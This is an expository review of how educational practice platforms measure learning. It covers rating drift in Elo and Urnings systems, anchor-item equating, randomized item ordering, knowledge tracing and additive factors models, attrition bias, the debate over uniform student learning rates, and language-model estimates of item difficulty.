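Chess ratings measure players against each other rather than against fixed items, and they have drifted too. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, a report on the ratings of the international chess federation FIDE, Sonas (2024) argues that many young players enter the system underrated and keep improving. They take points from established players, who become slightly underrated themselves and take points from their next opponents. Ratings at the lower end fell furthest, so rating gaps came to exaggerate differences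 in strength. Players with a 200-point advantage were expected to score 76% but scored 68%.

As a correction, Sonas proposed a one-time increase for players rated below 2000, of about 400 points for a player near 1000 and about 200 for one near 1500. FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024) announced that the increase took effect on 1 March 2024. These players' ratings therefore jumped between February and March of that year without any improvement in their chess.

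### Ratings that spread apart

Even when the average is kept from drifting, another problem can arise without anybody learning. Bolsinova and colleagues simulated 1,000 students who each answered 1,000 questions from a pool of 200, with every true ability and difficulty held constant. They compared choosing questions at random with choosing them to suit the student's current rating. In half of the simulations, the software used the true difficulties, and in the other half it updated its difficulty estimates after every answer.

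| How the software chose items | Difficulties fixed | Difficulties updated |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Ratings settled | Ratings settled |
| To suit the student's rating | Ratings settled | Ratings kept spreading apart |

Where the ratings settled, they were close to the true values, though slightly biased. When the system chose tasks adaptively and also updated their difficulties, as many learning platforms do, the ratings of strong students kept rising and those of weak students kept falling. A chart of these ratings would show some students improving and others getting worse, even though no student's ability had changed.

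The ratings spread apart because the software chooses items by ratings that contain errors. When it picks a hard item for a strong student, the item's rating is more likely to be too high. The item is then easier than its rating suggests, so the student succeeds more often than expected and gains points. Hard items also go more often to students whose ratings are too high. These students fail more often than expected, so the hard items gain points too. Weak students and easy items lose points in the same way, and each round makes the errors larger. When Bolsinova and colleagues had the software choose by true ability and difficulty instead, the ratings stopped spreading.

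The proposed remedy gives each student and each item two ratings. The first student and item ratings change only after odd-numbered answers, and the second ratings only after even-numbered ones. The software uses the second ratings to choose items for updating the first, and vice versa, so a lucky streak in one set of ratings doesn't affect which items are used to update that set. Teachers can see the average of a student's two ratings, and the correlation between the two sets shows how reliable the ratings are.

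In simulation, these parallel ratings did settle, but each uses only half of the answers, and they took about five times as long to settle as ordinary Elo ratings did with randomly chosen items. A small bias also remained. The method would not by itself stop the drift at Prowise Learn, because within each set of ratings, an answer still moves the student's rating and the item's rating by equal and opposite amounts. A platform whose students are learning would also need a way to keep the item ratings from drifting.

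*Tracking with (Un)Certainty*, by Hofman, Brinkhuis and colleagues (2020), describes an alternative called Urnings that deals with both problems. Each learner and each item has an imaginary urn of green and red marbles, and the share of green marbles is the rating. After each answer, the software draws one marble from each of the two urns, repeating the draw until the colours differ. This simulates an answer, which is right if the learner's marble is green and wrong if it is red. When the simulated and actual answers agree, nothing changes. When the learner was right and the simulated answer was wrong, the software replaces a red marble with a green one in the learner's urn and a green one with a red one in the item's urn. It cancels some of these exchanges at random, with probabilities that correct for how it chooses items.

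Unlike Elo, Urnings gives each rating a known margin of error. For a learner with 30 marbles and a true share of 70% green, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/30), or about 8 percentage points. More marbles make the rating more precise but slower to move. In one simulation with 60 marbles, after a learner's ability suddenly changed, the rating took 93 answers to come within the expected range of the new value. A platform can keep the scale constant over time by fixing the total number of green marbles in a core set of items. *Tracking a multitude of abilities as they develop* (Bolsinova, Brinkhuis and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to several related abilities.

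*Keeping Elo alive* cites real data in which the spreading was small, with the standard deviation of ability rising by only about 3% in four years. Its simulations used the same large K throughout, whereas many platforms reduce K for items that have already had many answers, which nearly fixes their difficulty. The spreading also preserves the order of the learners, so the software can still choose suitable items. On this evidence, the drift of the whole scale is the more pressing problem for a platform that wants to measure growth. In one Prowise Learn game, that drift moved the average item by nine rating points in two years.

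### Anchor items

School tests have the same problem when the questions change each year. Test makers solve it by equating, which means putting the results of different tests on one scale. A common method is to include some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both tests.

For example, a class takes a test in September and another in June. Ten anchor items appear in both, and the other questions in June are new. The test makers calibrate each test separately, setting the class's average ability to zero both times. The anchors have an average difficulty of 0.5 on the September scale and −0.3 on the June scale. If the anchors are as hard in June as they were in September, zero on the June scale corresponds to 0.8 logits on the September scale. The test makers add 0.8 to every ability and difficulty from June to put them on the September scale. The class's June average becomes 0.8,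 so the learning gain is 0.8 logits, and the difficulties of the new questions are now on the September scale too.

This adjustment is correct only if the anchors stayed equally hard. Suppose instead that the class learned nothing about the subject, but four of the ten anchors leaked, and each became two logits easier for the class. The average difficulty of the anchors would again fall by 0.8, and the test makers would again add 0.8 to every result. The students would appear to have gained 0.8 logits in the subject, although they had learned only four answers. The error would also raise the estimated difficulty of every new question by 0.8 and carry over to later tests that use those questions as anchors.

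Checking each anchor separately would reveal this leak, because four would have moved by two logits while the other six stayed the same. The test makers could then drop those four and calculate the constant from the rest. But if all ten had leaked and each had become 0.8 logits easier, no anchor would stand out. The June answers would look exactly like those of a class that had learned, and no statistical check on those answers could expose the mistake.

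Memory causes a similar but smaller problem. A student who sees the same question twice may recall the answer without being able to solve another question like it. This is especially likely in practice software, which usually gives the right answer straight after a mistake. A platform can reduce the risk by giving no feedback on anchors, leaving long gaps between repeats, or showing the same learner different anchors each time. Each option takes some practice time or requires more items.

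Teaching is harder to deal with, because good teaching is supposed to make the anchors easier. If students learn to subtract, both the subtraction anchors and other subtraction problems become easier for them. If they drill the anchors or learn a trick that works only on them, only the anchors become easier. Vermeiren and colleagues report that children using Prowise Learn found such tricks, which solved a limited group of items, and the ratings of those items kept falling. The same tricks gave wrong answers on other items, whose ratings rose until some learners never saw them. Prowise Learn now labels such groups and spaces their items out, so that children are less likely to discover a trick.

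If those easily solved items had been the anchors, the trick would have counted as growth in the whole subject. An anchor can also become harder, for instance when schools stop teaching its topic, and the same calculation then understates what students have learned.

Even an anchor's position in the test can matter. NYU Steinhardt's *Does question ordering matter on a survey or exam?* describes work by Klint Kanopka and a colleague on how a question's position affects answers. Standard item response models have no term for this effect. If the anchors come at the start of the September test but at the end of the June test, when students are tired, the anchors will seem to have become harder. Test makers can avoid this by keeping the anchors in the same positions.

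### Changing the order at random

A platform can also measure learning by changing the order of its items at random. The reasoning needs only two items, A and B. One group of learners gets A and then B, and the other gets B and then A. If learners gain Δ between the first item and the second, the average log-odds of success change as follows:

A then B: Δ + (b_A − b_B)

B then A: Δ + (b_B − b_A)

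The average of the two changes is Δ because the difficulties cancel, so it can be calculated without knowing how hard either item is. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group learns much faster than the other.

*Platform-Embedded Measurement of Online Learning* (Naberman, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of experiment, run during ordinary use of StudyGo, a Dutch practice platform for secondary-school students. A random half of the students got question sets with the first and last questions swapped, and the rest got the regular order. The analysis covered 53,035 answers from 6,337 students, in 718 sets of about seven questions each. The table gives the estimated share of wrong answers.

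| | At the start of the set | At the end of the set |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that normally come first | 35% | 32% |
| Questions that normally come last | 24% | 21% |

Both kinds of question had an error rate about three percentage points lower at the end of a set than at the start. The odds of an error fell by 11% for the questions that normally come first (95% range 3% to 18%) and by 15% for those that normally come last (7% to 22%). This is a gain of about 0.14 logits (log-odds).

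Without the swap, StudyGo would have had only the regular order, in which errors fell from 35% on the first question to 21% on the last. Most of that 14-point drop came from the last questions being easier, but it could have been mistaken for rapid learning. When both appeared at the start, the questions that normally came last had an error rate 11 points lower than those that normally came first. When Naberman and colleagues compared the same questions in different positions, only about a fifth of the apparent improvement remained.

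Even those three points may not all be lasting learning. The experiment measured accuracy within a single sitting, and nobody tested the students a day or a month later. Pelánek and colleagues warn that one item can make the next easier through short-term memory or a shared structure, which provides little evidence of long-term learning. The swap removes the effect of a question's difficulty, but the estimate still includes everything else that changes between the start and the end of a set, such as warming up or tiredness.

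Naberman and colleagues also caution that questions often get harder or easier across a set, and that swapping two of them does not fully separate this trend from learning. The five or so questions in the middle stayed in place, so the experiment cannot show how much of the change in errors on them came from practice. Students might also approach the last question in a better frame of mind after questions that get easier than after questions that get harder. Moving more questions would help distinguish these effects.

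The way the sets were chosen is a more serious worry. Naberman and colleagues fitted a learning curve to each set and kept only those in which errors fell from question to question and the curve fitted well. They wanted sets whose questions all concerned one topic, so that practice on the early questions could help with the later ones. But a set can also meet these criteria because its last questions are easy, which may explain part of the 11-point difference in the table. The results therefore apply to sets with falling error rates, and practice may help less, or not at all, in the excluded sets.

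The screening could also have created part of the effect. In a set where nobody learns, students will sometimes, by luck, make unusually many mistakes on the first question and unusually few on the last. Such a set is more likely to pass the screening. If the lucky answers then enter the analysis, they raise the error rate at the start and lower it at the end, as learning would. Naberman and colleagues do not state whether they screened the sets on the same answers they analysed. Screening on earlier answers, or on the middle questions alone, would have removed this doubt.

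The analysis left out sessions in which students skipped questions or did not finish in one sitting, so it doesn't cover learners who stop early. It also compared positions within StudyGo, not StudyGo with a textbook or another app. Naberman works for the company that develops StudyGo and Das was an intern there, though they state that the company did not influence the analysis. The three points are weak evidence that the platform teaches. The experiment shows more convincingly how much a simple before-and-after comparison can overstate learning, because the 11-point difference between the questions is far too large for luck or warming up to explain.

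Platforms that adapt to each learner can use the same idea without shuffling whole courses. Pelánek and colleagues suggest choosing a few items at random from a reasonable range, which learners may barely notice. These random items can also reveal mistakes in the software. If a tutor is built on the wrong assumption that students must master topic A before topic B, it will never offer B to students who have not mastered A, so its data cannot show that some of them could have done B. In Pelánek and colleagues' geography app, the estimated difficulty of identifying European countries depended much more on whether the app chose questions adaptively or at random than on which of two methods produced the estimates.

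Every random item replaces one that the software predicted would suit the learner better. *Item Ordering Biases in Educational Data* (2019) treats this as a trade-off between exploring, to learn more about the items, and exploiting what is already known. To measure growth over months, a platform could give an item to a random half of its learners in September and to the other half in March. The difference in success rates would not depend on any estimate of the item's difficulty. But it would also include the effect of whatever the learners had been taught elsewhere in the meantime, and the March group might have heard the answer from the September group.

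## How is learning estimated from practice records, and what distorts it?

Few platforms give items in random order, so researchers mostly estimate learning from ordinary practice records. The Rasch model cannot estimate learning alone, because it gives each person a single ability for the whole record. Models of learning let the chance of success change from one attempt to the next. Most divide a subject into skills, such as adding fractions or finding the area of a circle, and count attempts at each skill separately.

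### Mastered or not mastered

Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in 1994, assumes that a learner either has a skill or doesn't. The software cannot observe this directly, so it estimates the probability of mastery, L, and updates it after every answer. Sigfrid, Fackle-Fornius and Miller describe the calculation in *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024). The calculation uses four probabilities for each skill: that a learner has it at the start, that a learner acquires it at each attempt (learn), that someone who has it answers wrongly (slip), and that someone who lacks it answers correctly (guess).

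After a right answer:

L′ = L(1 − slip) / [L(1 − slip) + (1 − L) × guess]

After a wrong answer:

L′ = L × slip / [L × slip + (1 − L)(1 − guess)]

The software then allows for the chance that the learner picked up the skill from the attempt itself:

new L = L′ + (1 − L′) × learn

Suppose a learner answers six items on one skill and gets them wrong, right, wrong, right, right and right. The probability of mastery, L, starts at 25%, and the learn, slip and guess probabilities are 8%, 12% and 30%. People with the skill would get the first item wrong 12% of the time and people without it 70% of the time, so the wrong answer lowers L from 25% to 5%. Accounting for the chance that the learner learned from the attempt raises it to 13%. After all six answers, L is 88%. Many tutors let learners stop at 95%, which this learner would reach with one more right answer.

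The basic model allows for guesses and slips, but it uses the same four numbers for every learner, so it doesn't allow for people learning at different speeds. It also treats all items on a skill as equally hard.

### Counting attempts

The Additive Factors Model, from 2006, adds a learning term to the Rasch model:

log-odds of success = θ − b + γT

Here θ is the learner's ability at the start, b is the difficulty of the skill, T is the number of earlier attempts at it, and γ is the gain in logits from each attempt. If an item needs several skills, the model adds their terms. It adjusts for learners' starting ability and each skill's difficulty, but assumes everyone learns a given skill at the same rate and gains as much from a wrong answer as from a right one.

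The individual version, known as iAFM, gives each learner a rate as well:

log-odds of success = θ − b + (δ + δᵢ + γₖ)T

The average learning rate is δ, learner i's deviation from it is δᵢ, and skill k's deviation is γₖ. A learner with a δᵢ of 0.02 gains 0.02 logits more per attempt than the average learner on the same skill.

Performance Factors Analysis, published in 2009, counts right and wrong answers separately:

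log-odds of success = −b + γs + ρf

Here, s and f are the numbers of right and wrong answers the learner has given on the skill so far, and γ and ρ are the changes that follow each right and wrong answer, respectively. The model has no term for starting ability, so a strong newcomer looks average until they have given enough right answers.

The table compares knowledge tracing and Performance Factors Analysis on the same six answers. In Performance Factors Analysis, the log-odds of a right answer start at −0.2. They rise by 0.3 after each right answer and by 0.1 after each wrong one, since a learner can also learn from a mistake.

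| Attempt | Result | Probability of mastery (knowledge tracing) | Predicted success (knowledge tracing) | Predicted success (performance factors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | 25% | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | Right | 13% | 38% | 48% |
| 3 | Wrong | 36% | 51% | 55% |
| 4 | Right | 16% | 39% | 57% |
| 5 | Right | 41% | 54% | 65% |
| 6 | Right | 70% | 70% | 71% |
| Next | – | 88% | 81% | 77% |

Each row gives the estimates just before the attempt. The knowledge tracing estimate swings widely because the method treats every answer as evidence of whether the learner knows the skill or doesn't. The Performance Factors Analysis estimate rises steadily, even after mistakes.

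The two models also treat the order of the answers differently. If the learner had given the same six answers in reverse order, ending with a mistake, Performance Factors Analysis would still predict 77% for the next item, because it uses only the total numbers of right and wrong answers. Knowledge tracing would estimate the probability of mastery at 60% instead of 88%. The Additive Factors Model, once its parameters were fixed, would make the same prediction after any six answers, because it counts only attempts. Researchers therefore use it mostly to study skills and groups of students, and use the other two to follow individuals.

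### Ability that moves

Item response models can also let ability change. In T-SKIRT, the model by Ekanadham and Karklin, ability takes a random walk. It may rise or fall by a random amount between attempts, so an old answer carries less information about present ability than a recent one. The model handles this by lowering the discrimination of the older item:

effective a = a / √(1 + a²vn)

Here a is the item's usual discrimination, n is the number of attempts since the answer, and v is the variance that each attempt adds to ability. With a = 1 and v = 0.1, an answer from ten attempts ago has an effective discrimination of 0.71, and one from thirty attempts ago has 0.5. On about a million real answers, letting ability change over time raised the model's accuracy in predicting the next answer from 72.0% to 74.2%. Adding separate abilities for related concepts raised it to 74.8%.

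Unlike the basic versions of the other models, T-SKIRT accounts for the difficulty of each item, but it needs those difficulties in advance. Ekanadham and Karklin estimated them from a separate part of the data with a model that held ability constant. If learners improve during a course, such a model can rate the later items as easier than they are, and T-SKIRT would then underestimate growth.

Sigfrid and colleagues propose a method that also needs known difficulties but assumes no particular pattern of growth over time. It pools all learners' answers at a given attempt, such as the tenth, and estimates how ability is distributed in that group. It then uses Elo ratings to place each learner in that distribution. The method tracked rapid changes in ability more accurately than ordinary Elo ratings did.

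### Harder items within a skill

The Additive Factors Model gives each skill a difficulty but has no difficulty for individual items. Suppose learners gain 0.12 logits per attempt, and the items within the skill get harder by 0.08 logits each time. The true log-odds of success are:

θ + 0.12T − (b + 0.08T) = θ − b + 0.04T

The fitted learning rate is 0.04 logits per attempt, a third of the real rate of 0.12. Going from a 50% to an 80% chance of success on an item of fixed difficulty requires a gain of 1.39 logits. That takes about 12 attempts at the real rate, but would appear to take about 35 at the fitted rate. If the items got harder by 0.15 logits per attempt, the fitted rate would be negative, and practice would seem to make people worse.

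Something similar happened with RoboMission, a site that teaches introductory programming. Effenberger, Pelánek and Čechák (2020), in *Exploration of the Robustness and Generalizability of the Additive Factors Model*, fitted the model to 85,000 attempts by 5,800 students at 85 problems. Students generally moved from easier problems to harder ones. For the four concepts they plotted, the fitted chance of failure rose with practice or stayed about the same. Taken literally, this would mean that practice with a concept such as loops taught students nothing about it.

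The model also predicted students' results less accurately than a baseline that used only each problem's average success rate. When Effenberger and colleagues added a term for each problem, the model beat the baseline. But better predictions don't prove that a model describes learning correctly. The researchers also invented up to ten meaningless skills and assigned each to a random tenth of the problems. These skills improved the predictions in 60% of trials, because they let the model crudely account for differences in problem difficulty.

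Even with a term for each item, the model can recover the real learning rate only if learners meet the items in different orders.

### Who is still practising?

A learning curve plots the success rate (or the error rate) against the number of attempts. Each point averages only the learners who made that many attempts. Suppose half of 100 learners start with a 70% success rate and half with 30%, so the average on the first attempt is 50%. By the tenth attempt everyone has improved by ten percentage points, but 40 of the stronger learners have met the tutor's standard and stopped. The remaining ten succeed 80% of the time and the 50 weaker learners 40%, so the average has fallen to 47% even though every learner improved.

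Mastery attrition is the loss of successful learners from practice records. Pelánek and colleagues simulated it with students who all gained 0.15 logits per attempt. The learning curve showed clear improvement when every student completed every item, but it was much flatter and noisier when students stopped after three correct answers in a row.

When weaker users give up, they cause the opposite error, a false appearance of improvement. An app that people use by choice may lose both weaker and stronger learners at the same time, so its learning curve could be too steep, too flat, or correct only by chance.

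Averaging all students into one learning curve can hide improvement. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2013 analysis by Murray and colleagues of Cognitive Tutor, a mathematics program that moves students on when they reach mastery. About 70% of the skills whose overall curves showed no learning did show it when Murray and colleagues drew separate curves for different groups of students. A company that relied on the overall curves might have rewritten lessons that were working.

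Grouping learners by how many attempts they needed, however, can make it look as if they learned when they did not. Suppose practice stops after three correct answers in a row, and a learner who never improves has a 50% chance on every item. This learner will need 14 attempts on average, and the last three answers will always be correct. Every group's curve will therefore end in success whether or not anyone learned. The same effect can distort a comparison of models. Pelánek and colleagues point out that if students answer at random and the test uses only their last answers, a model that predicts 70% success will look better than one that correctly predicts 50%.

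*On the Learning Curve Attrition Bias in Additive Factor Modeling* (Goutte, Durand and Léger, 2018) proposes keeping learners in the curve after they leave. The method combines the observed results with the model's predictions for the missing attempts. In the example of 100 learners, this would add back the 40 strong learners at about 80% and bring the average on the tenth attempt to 60%. The correction can only be as good as the model, and a model that ignores item difficulty would fill the gaps with predictions based on the wrong learning rate.

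Stopping practice at mastery can also distort a fitted model's parameters. Pelánek and colleagues simulated student answers with a knowledge tracing model and then fitted the same kind of model to them, once with 20 answers from every student and once with students who stopped after three correct answers in a row.

| | True value | Fitted, 20 answers each | Fitted, stopping after three right in a row |
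|---|---|---|---|
| Mastery at the start | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Learn | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Slip | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Guess | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

Taken at face value, the last column means that nearly three-quarters of the students knew the skill before they began, and that students who know it still get more than half of the items wrong. A tutor that used these values could let people stop practicing far too early. In the worked example, which used the true values, the probability of mastery after four answers was 41%. With the distorted values it would be 97%, so a tutor with a 95% threshold would let the learner stop after getting two of the four answers wrong.

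Pelánek and colleagues do not identify the cause. In theory, a stopping rule that depends only on recorded answers should not bias a maximum likelihood fit of the correct model, given enough data. The error may have come from the fitting procedure, or from short records that several sets of parameter values fit almost equally well.

When a model is wrong about how people learn, its estimates can depend on the length of the record even without a stopping rule. In another simulation, students improved gradually, by 0.4 logits per attempt, while knowledge tracing assumes a sudden step from not knowing to knowing. The estimated slip probability was 29% when the model was fitted to the first five answers, but 3% when it was fitted to 25 answers from the same kind of student. Real learning seldom matches any of these models exactly, and this mismatch is central to a dispute about whether some people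 learn faster than others.

### Do all students learn at the same rate?

In 2023, Koedinger, Carvalho, Liu and McLaughlin reported what they called an astonishing regularity in student learning rate. They fitted the individual Additive Factors Model to 27 practice datasets containing 1.3 million attempts by nearly 7,000 learners in mathematics, science, language and computing. According to Lee and colleagues, the typical student began at about 65% accuracy and needed about seven attempts at a skill to reach 80%. Starting knowledge varied widely, with the middle half of students spanning 0.83 logits, but learning rates varied little, with the middle half spanning only 0.018 logits per attempt.

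Koedinger and colleagues concluded that gaps in achievement come from differences in opportunities to learn. In Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, Koedinger tells students who have had fewer opportunities that if they stick to it, "you will make just as much progress as anyone else." The Hechinger Report wrote that the study offered hope that anyone could learn anything with well-designed exercises and some effort.

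They had tried to rule out that the model simply couldn't detect differences between students. When they simulated students whose learning rates differed more, the model recovered the differences. It also found large differences between skills, with the middle half of their learning rates spanning 0.132 logits per attempt. Students did differ somewhat, since giving them individual rates improved the fit in 21 of the 27 datasets, even after a penalty for the extra parameters.

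Others have since found the same pattern. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, used records of more than 15,000 students on six topics in MATHia, the successor to Cognitive Tutor. All three work for Carnegie Learning, which makes MATHia. Starting knowledge again varied much more than learning rates, but the spread of learning rates depended heavily on the topic. Rates were nearly identical for the area of composite figures, where the middle half of students spanned 0.006 logits per attempt around an average of 0.16. For the parts of quadrilaterals, the middle half spanned 0.118, about a quarter of the 0.45 average. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports nearly parallel learning curves in general chemistry, among students whose initial accuracy mostly lay between 54% and 69%.

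The most recent replication comes from Campus AI, whose app uses language models to write both the list of skills and the exercises. *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 366,127 attempts by 7,161 students. The table shows how many attempts students needed to reach 80%, first for those who differ in starting knowledge and then for those who differ in learning rate.

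| | Starting knowledge: lower quarter | Starting knowledge: upper quarter | Learning rate: lower quarter | Learning rate: upper quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koedinger and colleagues | About 13 | About 4 | About 8 | About 7 |
| Beauchesne and colleagues | 12.2 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 7.0 |

("Lower quarter" and "upper quarter" mean the 25th and 75th percentiles.)

Beauchesne and colleagues conclude that their generated skills correspond to real units of knowledge, because students learned them with the same regularity as skills written by experts. The evidence is weak. The researchers adjusted for the type of exercise and for the app making the first two exercises on each skill easier. But the app generates skills separately from each student's materials, so most skills had only one student. As the researchers acknowledge, this makes it hard to tell a fast learner from an easy skill. They also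 dropped skills with fewer than five attempts, and the whole analysis kept only a fifth of the 1.8 million attempts collected, so students who give up quickly are largely missing.

Half of the remaining students practised three skills or fewer. When a student has given few answers, the model pulls its estimate of that student's rate towards the average of all students, much as a prior does in ability testing. The estimates can therefore look alike because there are few answers. Lee and colleagues found this in one of Koedinger's datasets, where the typical student had given seven answers and the individual estimates varied much less than the model estimated that students really did.

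### What counts as a learning rate

Skycak argues in *Critique of Paper* that the learning rates differ more than the study's wording suggests. Their spread of 0.018 logits is small compared with the spread in starting knowledge, but it is a fifth of the typical gain of 0.09 logits per attempt, and the differences would add up over a long course.

Skycak also objects that the model counts everything learned before the first exercise as initial knowledge. Students in these datasets often had lectures or readings first. Suppose two students know nothing about a topic and attend the same lesson. One then starts the exercises at 80% accuracy and the other at 50%, and both improve by 0.09 logits per attempt. The model assigns them equal learning rates, although the first learned far more from the lesson. The finding therefore covers learning from practice with feedback, and does not show that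 people learn equally well from explanations.

The models also leave out the difficulty of individual items. If software gives harder items sooner to students who improve quickly, it can hide real differences between learners. A student who gains 0.20 logits per attempt on items that get harder by 0.15 has the same fitted rate, 0.05, as a student who gains 0.10 on items that get harder by 0.05. Nobody has shown that this explains the regularity, and it could only do so where the difficulty within a skill adapts to the student.

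### Capping practice at ten attempts

Lee and colleagues tested whether the result depends on which attempts the analysis includes. They obtained 26 of the 27 datasets and closely reproduced the original estimates. They then refitted the same model using only each student's first ten attempts at each skill, which was possible in 20 datasets. The estimated spread of learning rates rose in 18 of the 20, with a median increase of 118% across all 20. The estimated spread of starting knowledge barely changed, with a median change of −1.5%.

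Long records strongly influence the original estimates. In one online science course, only 16% of the sequences (one student's attempts at one skill) were longer than ten attempts, but they supplied 80% of the data. The model fits a straight line to each student's progress, but people usually improve quickly at first and then level off. If one student gains two logits over ten attempts, another gains one, and neither improves after that, their average gains over those ten attempts are 0.2 and 0.1 logits per attempt, a difference of 0.1. Over a hundred attempts, the averages fall to 0.02 and 0.01, a difference of only 0.01.

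Levelling off would also make the average learning rate look lower in long records. Capping did raise that average, but only by a median of 18%. The spread grew much more, so students also differed more relative to the average.

Lee and colleagues also fitted the model separately to sequences of up to ten attempts and to longer ones. In all nine datasets with enough of both, the spread and the average rate were larger for the short sequences. The table shows three of these datasets, in logits per attempt, with the spread as a standard deviation.

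| Dataset | Average rate: short sequences | Average rate: long sequences | Spread: short sequences | Spread: long sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-school geometry | 0.284 | 0.127 | 0.095 | 0.013 |
| College computer science | 0.266 | 0.077 | 0.114 | 0.039 |
| Primary-school fractions | 0.142 | −0.001 | 0.016 | 0.005 |

In the geometry data, a student one standard deviation above the average learned twice as fast as a student one standard deviation below it when estimated from the short sequences, but only 1.2 times as fast when estimated from the long ones.

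Estimates from the short sequences are not reliable either. Some sequences are short because the student mastered the skill quickly, others because the student gave up or the software offered only a few items. Having fewer attempts also makes individual learning rates harder to estimate precisely. Lee and colleagues say their results do not establish that students learn at substantially different rates. They did not test which mechanism caused the change, and they used only one cap.

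Koedinger and colleagues have strong evidence that students differ greatly in what they know when practice begins, since that result held under every change. They also found only small differences in the gain per attempt when they fitted a straight-line model to complete records. The replications extend this second result to more students and subjects, but they used much the same model on the same kind of record, so they could easily have the same faults. The reanalysis undermines the inference from these small estimated differences to the claim that people learn at nearly the same rate.

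Simpson and colleagues' estimates of average starting knowledge were so imprecise that they wrote that "all is not well" with the model on MATHia data. They also planned to study lessons that give every student the same number of practice opportunities, which would remove the differences in record length that affect the existing data. They expected learning rates to vary more in those lessons. Effenberger and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which Liu and Koedinger found that giving each student a separate learning rate did not improve predictions, but giving separate rates to groups of students did. One reading is that learning rates do differ, but a single student's record is usually too short to measure the difference.

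The same problem affects companies that compare learning rates between versions of a tutor. Suppose two versions teach equally well, so that students of either would gain one logit over the first five attempts and another quarter of a logit over the next fifteen. One version stops after five attempts and the other after twenty. Students gain 0.2 logits per attempt in the shorter version and about 0.06 in the longer one, so the shorter version seems to teach about three times as fast, although students of the longer one finish with higher ability. Comparing both versions over the first five attempts would remove this difference, provided the items were equally hard and the same kinds of student were still practising.

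## Where do difficulty values come from when AI writes or selects the tasks?

In the Rasch model, an error in the difficulty of the items becomes an equal error in the learner's estimated ability. Exam boards can calibrate their questions before using them, but an AI tutor may write a question seconds before a student sees it, and Campus AI's app writes most of its exercises for one student only. A new question has no past answers from which to estimate its difficulty, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) call the cold start problem in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* To get a difficulty value, a developer can collect answers from people, ask experts, have a language model predict the difficulty from the question's text, or have a model answer the question while playing the role of students.

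### Answers from people

Test makers usually calibrate new items alongside anchor items, and the precision of each difficulty estimate depends on how many people answer the item. If the test makers know those people's abilities and each person has an even chance of success, the standard error is 2/√n logits after n answers. That is 0.2 logits after 100 answers, but 2 logits after one. If only one student ever sees an item, that student's answer therefore gives almost no information about its difficulty.

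Pilot studies can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Take Out Your Calculators*). A cheaper option is to calibrate one question and assume that every variant an AI writes from it is equally hard. Liu, Murch and colleagues (2026, *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI*) tested this assumption in the midterm exams of a physics course with more than 220 students. They used 20 sets of AI-written problems. The problems in each set had the same underlying physics but different stories and numbers. In five sets, success rates differed between variants by more than chance would easily explain. If the variants were equally hard, about one set in 20 should show such a difference by chance.

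The variants in the other 15 sets may also differ in difficulty. The set with the widest spread of success rates passed the test because only about five students took each of its 48 variants (242 students in all), so chance alone could produce much of the spread. Small changes in wording also matter. One variant described a stunt performer falling 15 metres onto a crash mat but didn't make clear where the 15 metres ended, and students asked about it during the exam.

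### Expert ratings

Before anyone has answered an item, an expert can rate it by estimating what share of the intended learners would succeed. Averaging several experts' estimates evens out some of their individual errors, and the log-odds of the average give a difficulty. For learners with an ability of 0, a 70% success rate implies a difficulty of −0.85 and a 60% rate implies −0.41, so an error of ten percentage points shifts the difficulty by 0.44 logits.

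*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1998 study by Impara and Plake as evidence that expert ratings of difficulty agree only moderately with real results. Broad categories are easier to get right. In the national mathematics assessment that Acquaye and colleagues studied, pupils did better on average on questions that experts had labelled easy than on those labelled hard. But labels of easy, medium and hard are too coarse for measuring a gain of a few tenths of a logit.

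### Predictions from the text

A language model can rate an item's difficulty in seconds. Li and colleagues gave 21 models the questions and correct answers from four exams and compared the models' ratings with difficulties based on real test-takers. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if the model puts the items in exactly the right order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Exam | Items | Average of 21 models | Best model |
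|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

The ratings also covered too narrow a range and were mostly too low. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, found the same tendency when they compared ten models' ratings with the official difficulties of 1,031 questions from Brazil's national high-school exam. On a scale from 1 to 10, most models rated the questions about one point too easy on average, and OpenAI's o3 rated them about three points too easy. Even with each model's best prompt, typical errors ranged from 1.40 to 2.25 points across the models, while rating every question as average would have given an error of 1.19.

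A constant error in difficulty ratings doesn't affect measured growth. If a model rates every item one logit too easy, both of a learner's ability estimates are one logit too low, and the gain is still correct. The gain is wrong when the errors differ between early and late items, as they do when the ratings cover too narrow a range. The learner in the earlier example got eight of ten items right at a difficulty of −1 and later six of ten at a difficulty of 1, a gain of 1.02 logits. If a model had rated those items −0.5 and 0.5, the ability estimates would have been 0.89 and 0.91, a gain of only 0.02 logits.

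Models are usually better at comparing two items than at rating one. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) asked six models which of two medical exam questions would be harder for examinees. Each question appeared in at least 40 comparisons, and they converted the results to a difficulty scale with a formula of the same form as the Rasch model. They then combined the best model's comparisons with simple features such as question length, and fitted the combination to 370 questions of known difficulty from a licensing exam for physician assistants. On 158 other questions, the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.45. Adding the models' direct ratings and their own attempts at the questions raised it to 0.49, though this increase could be due to chance. Single ratings from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also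 reached 0.49.

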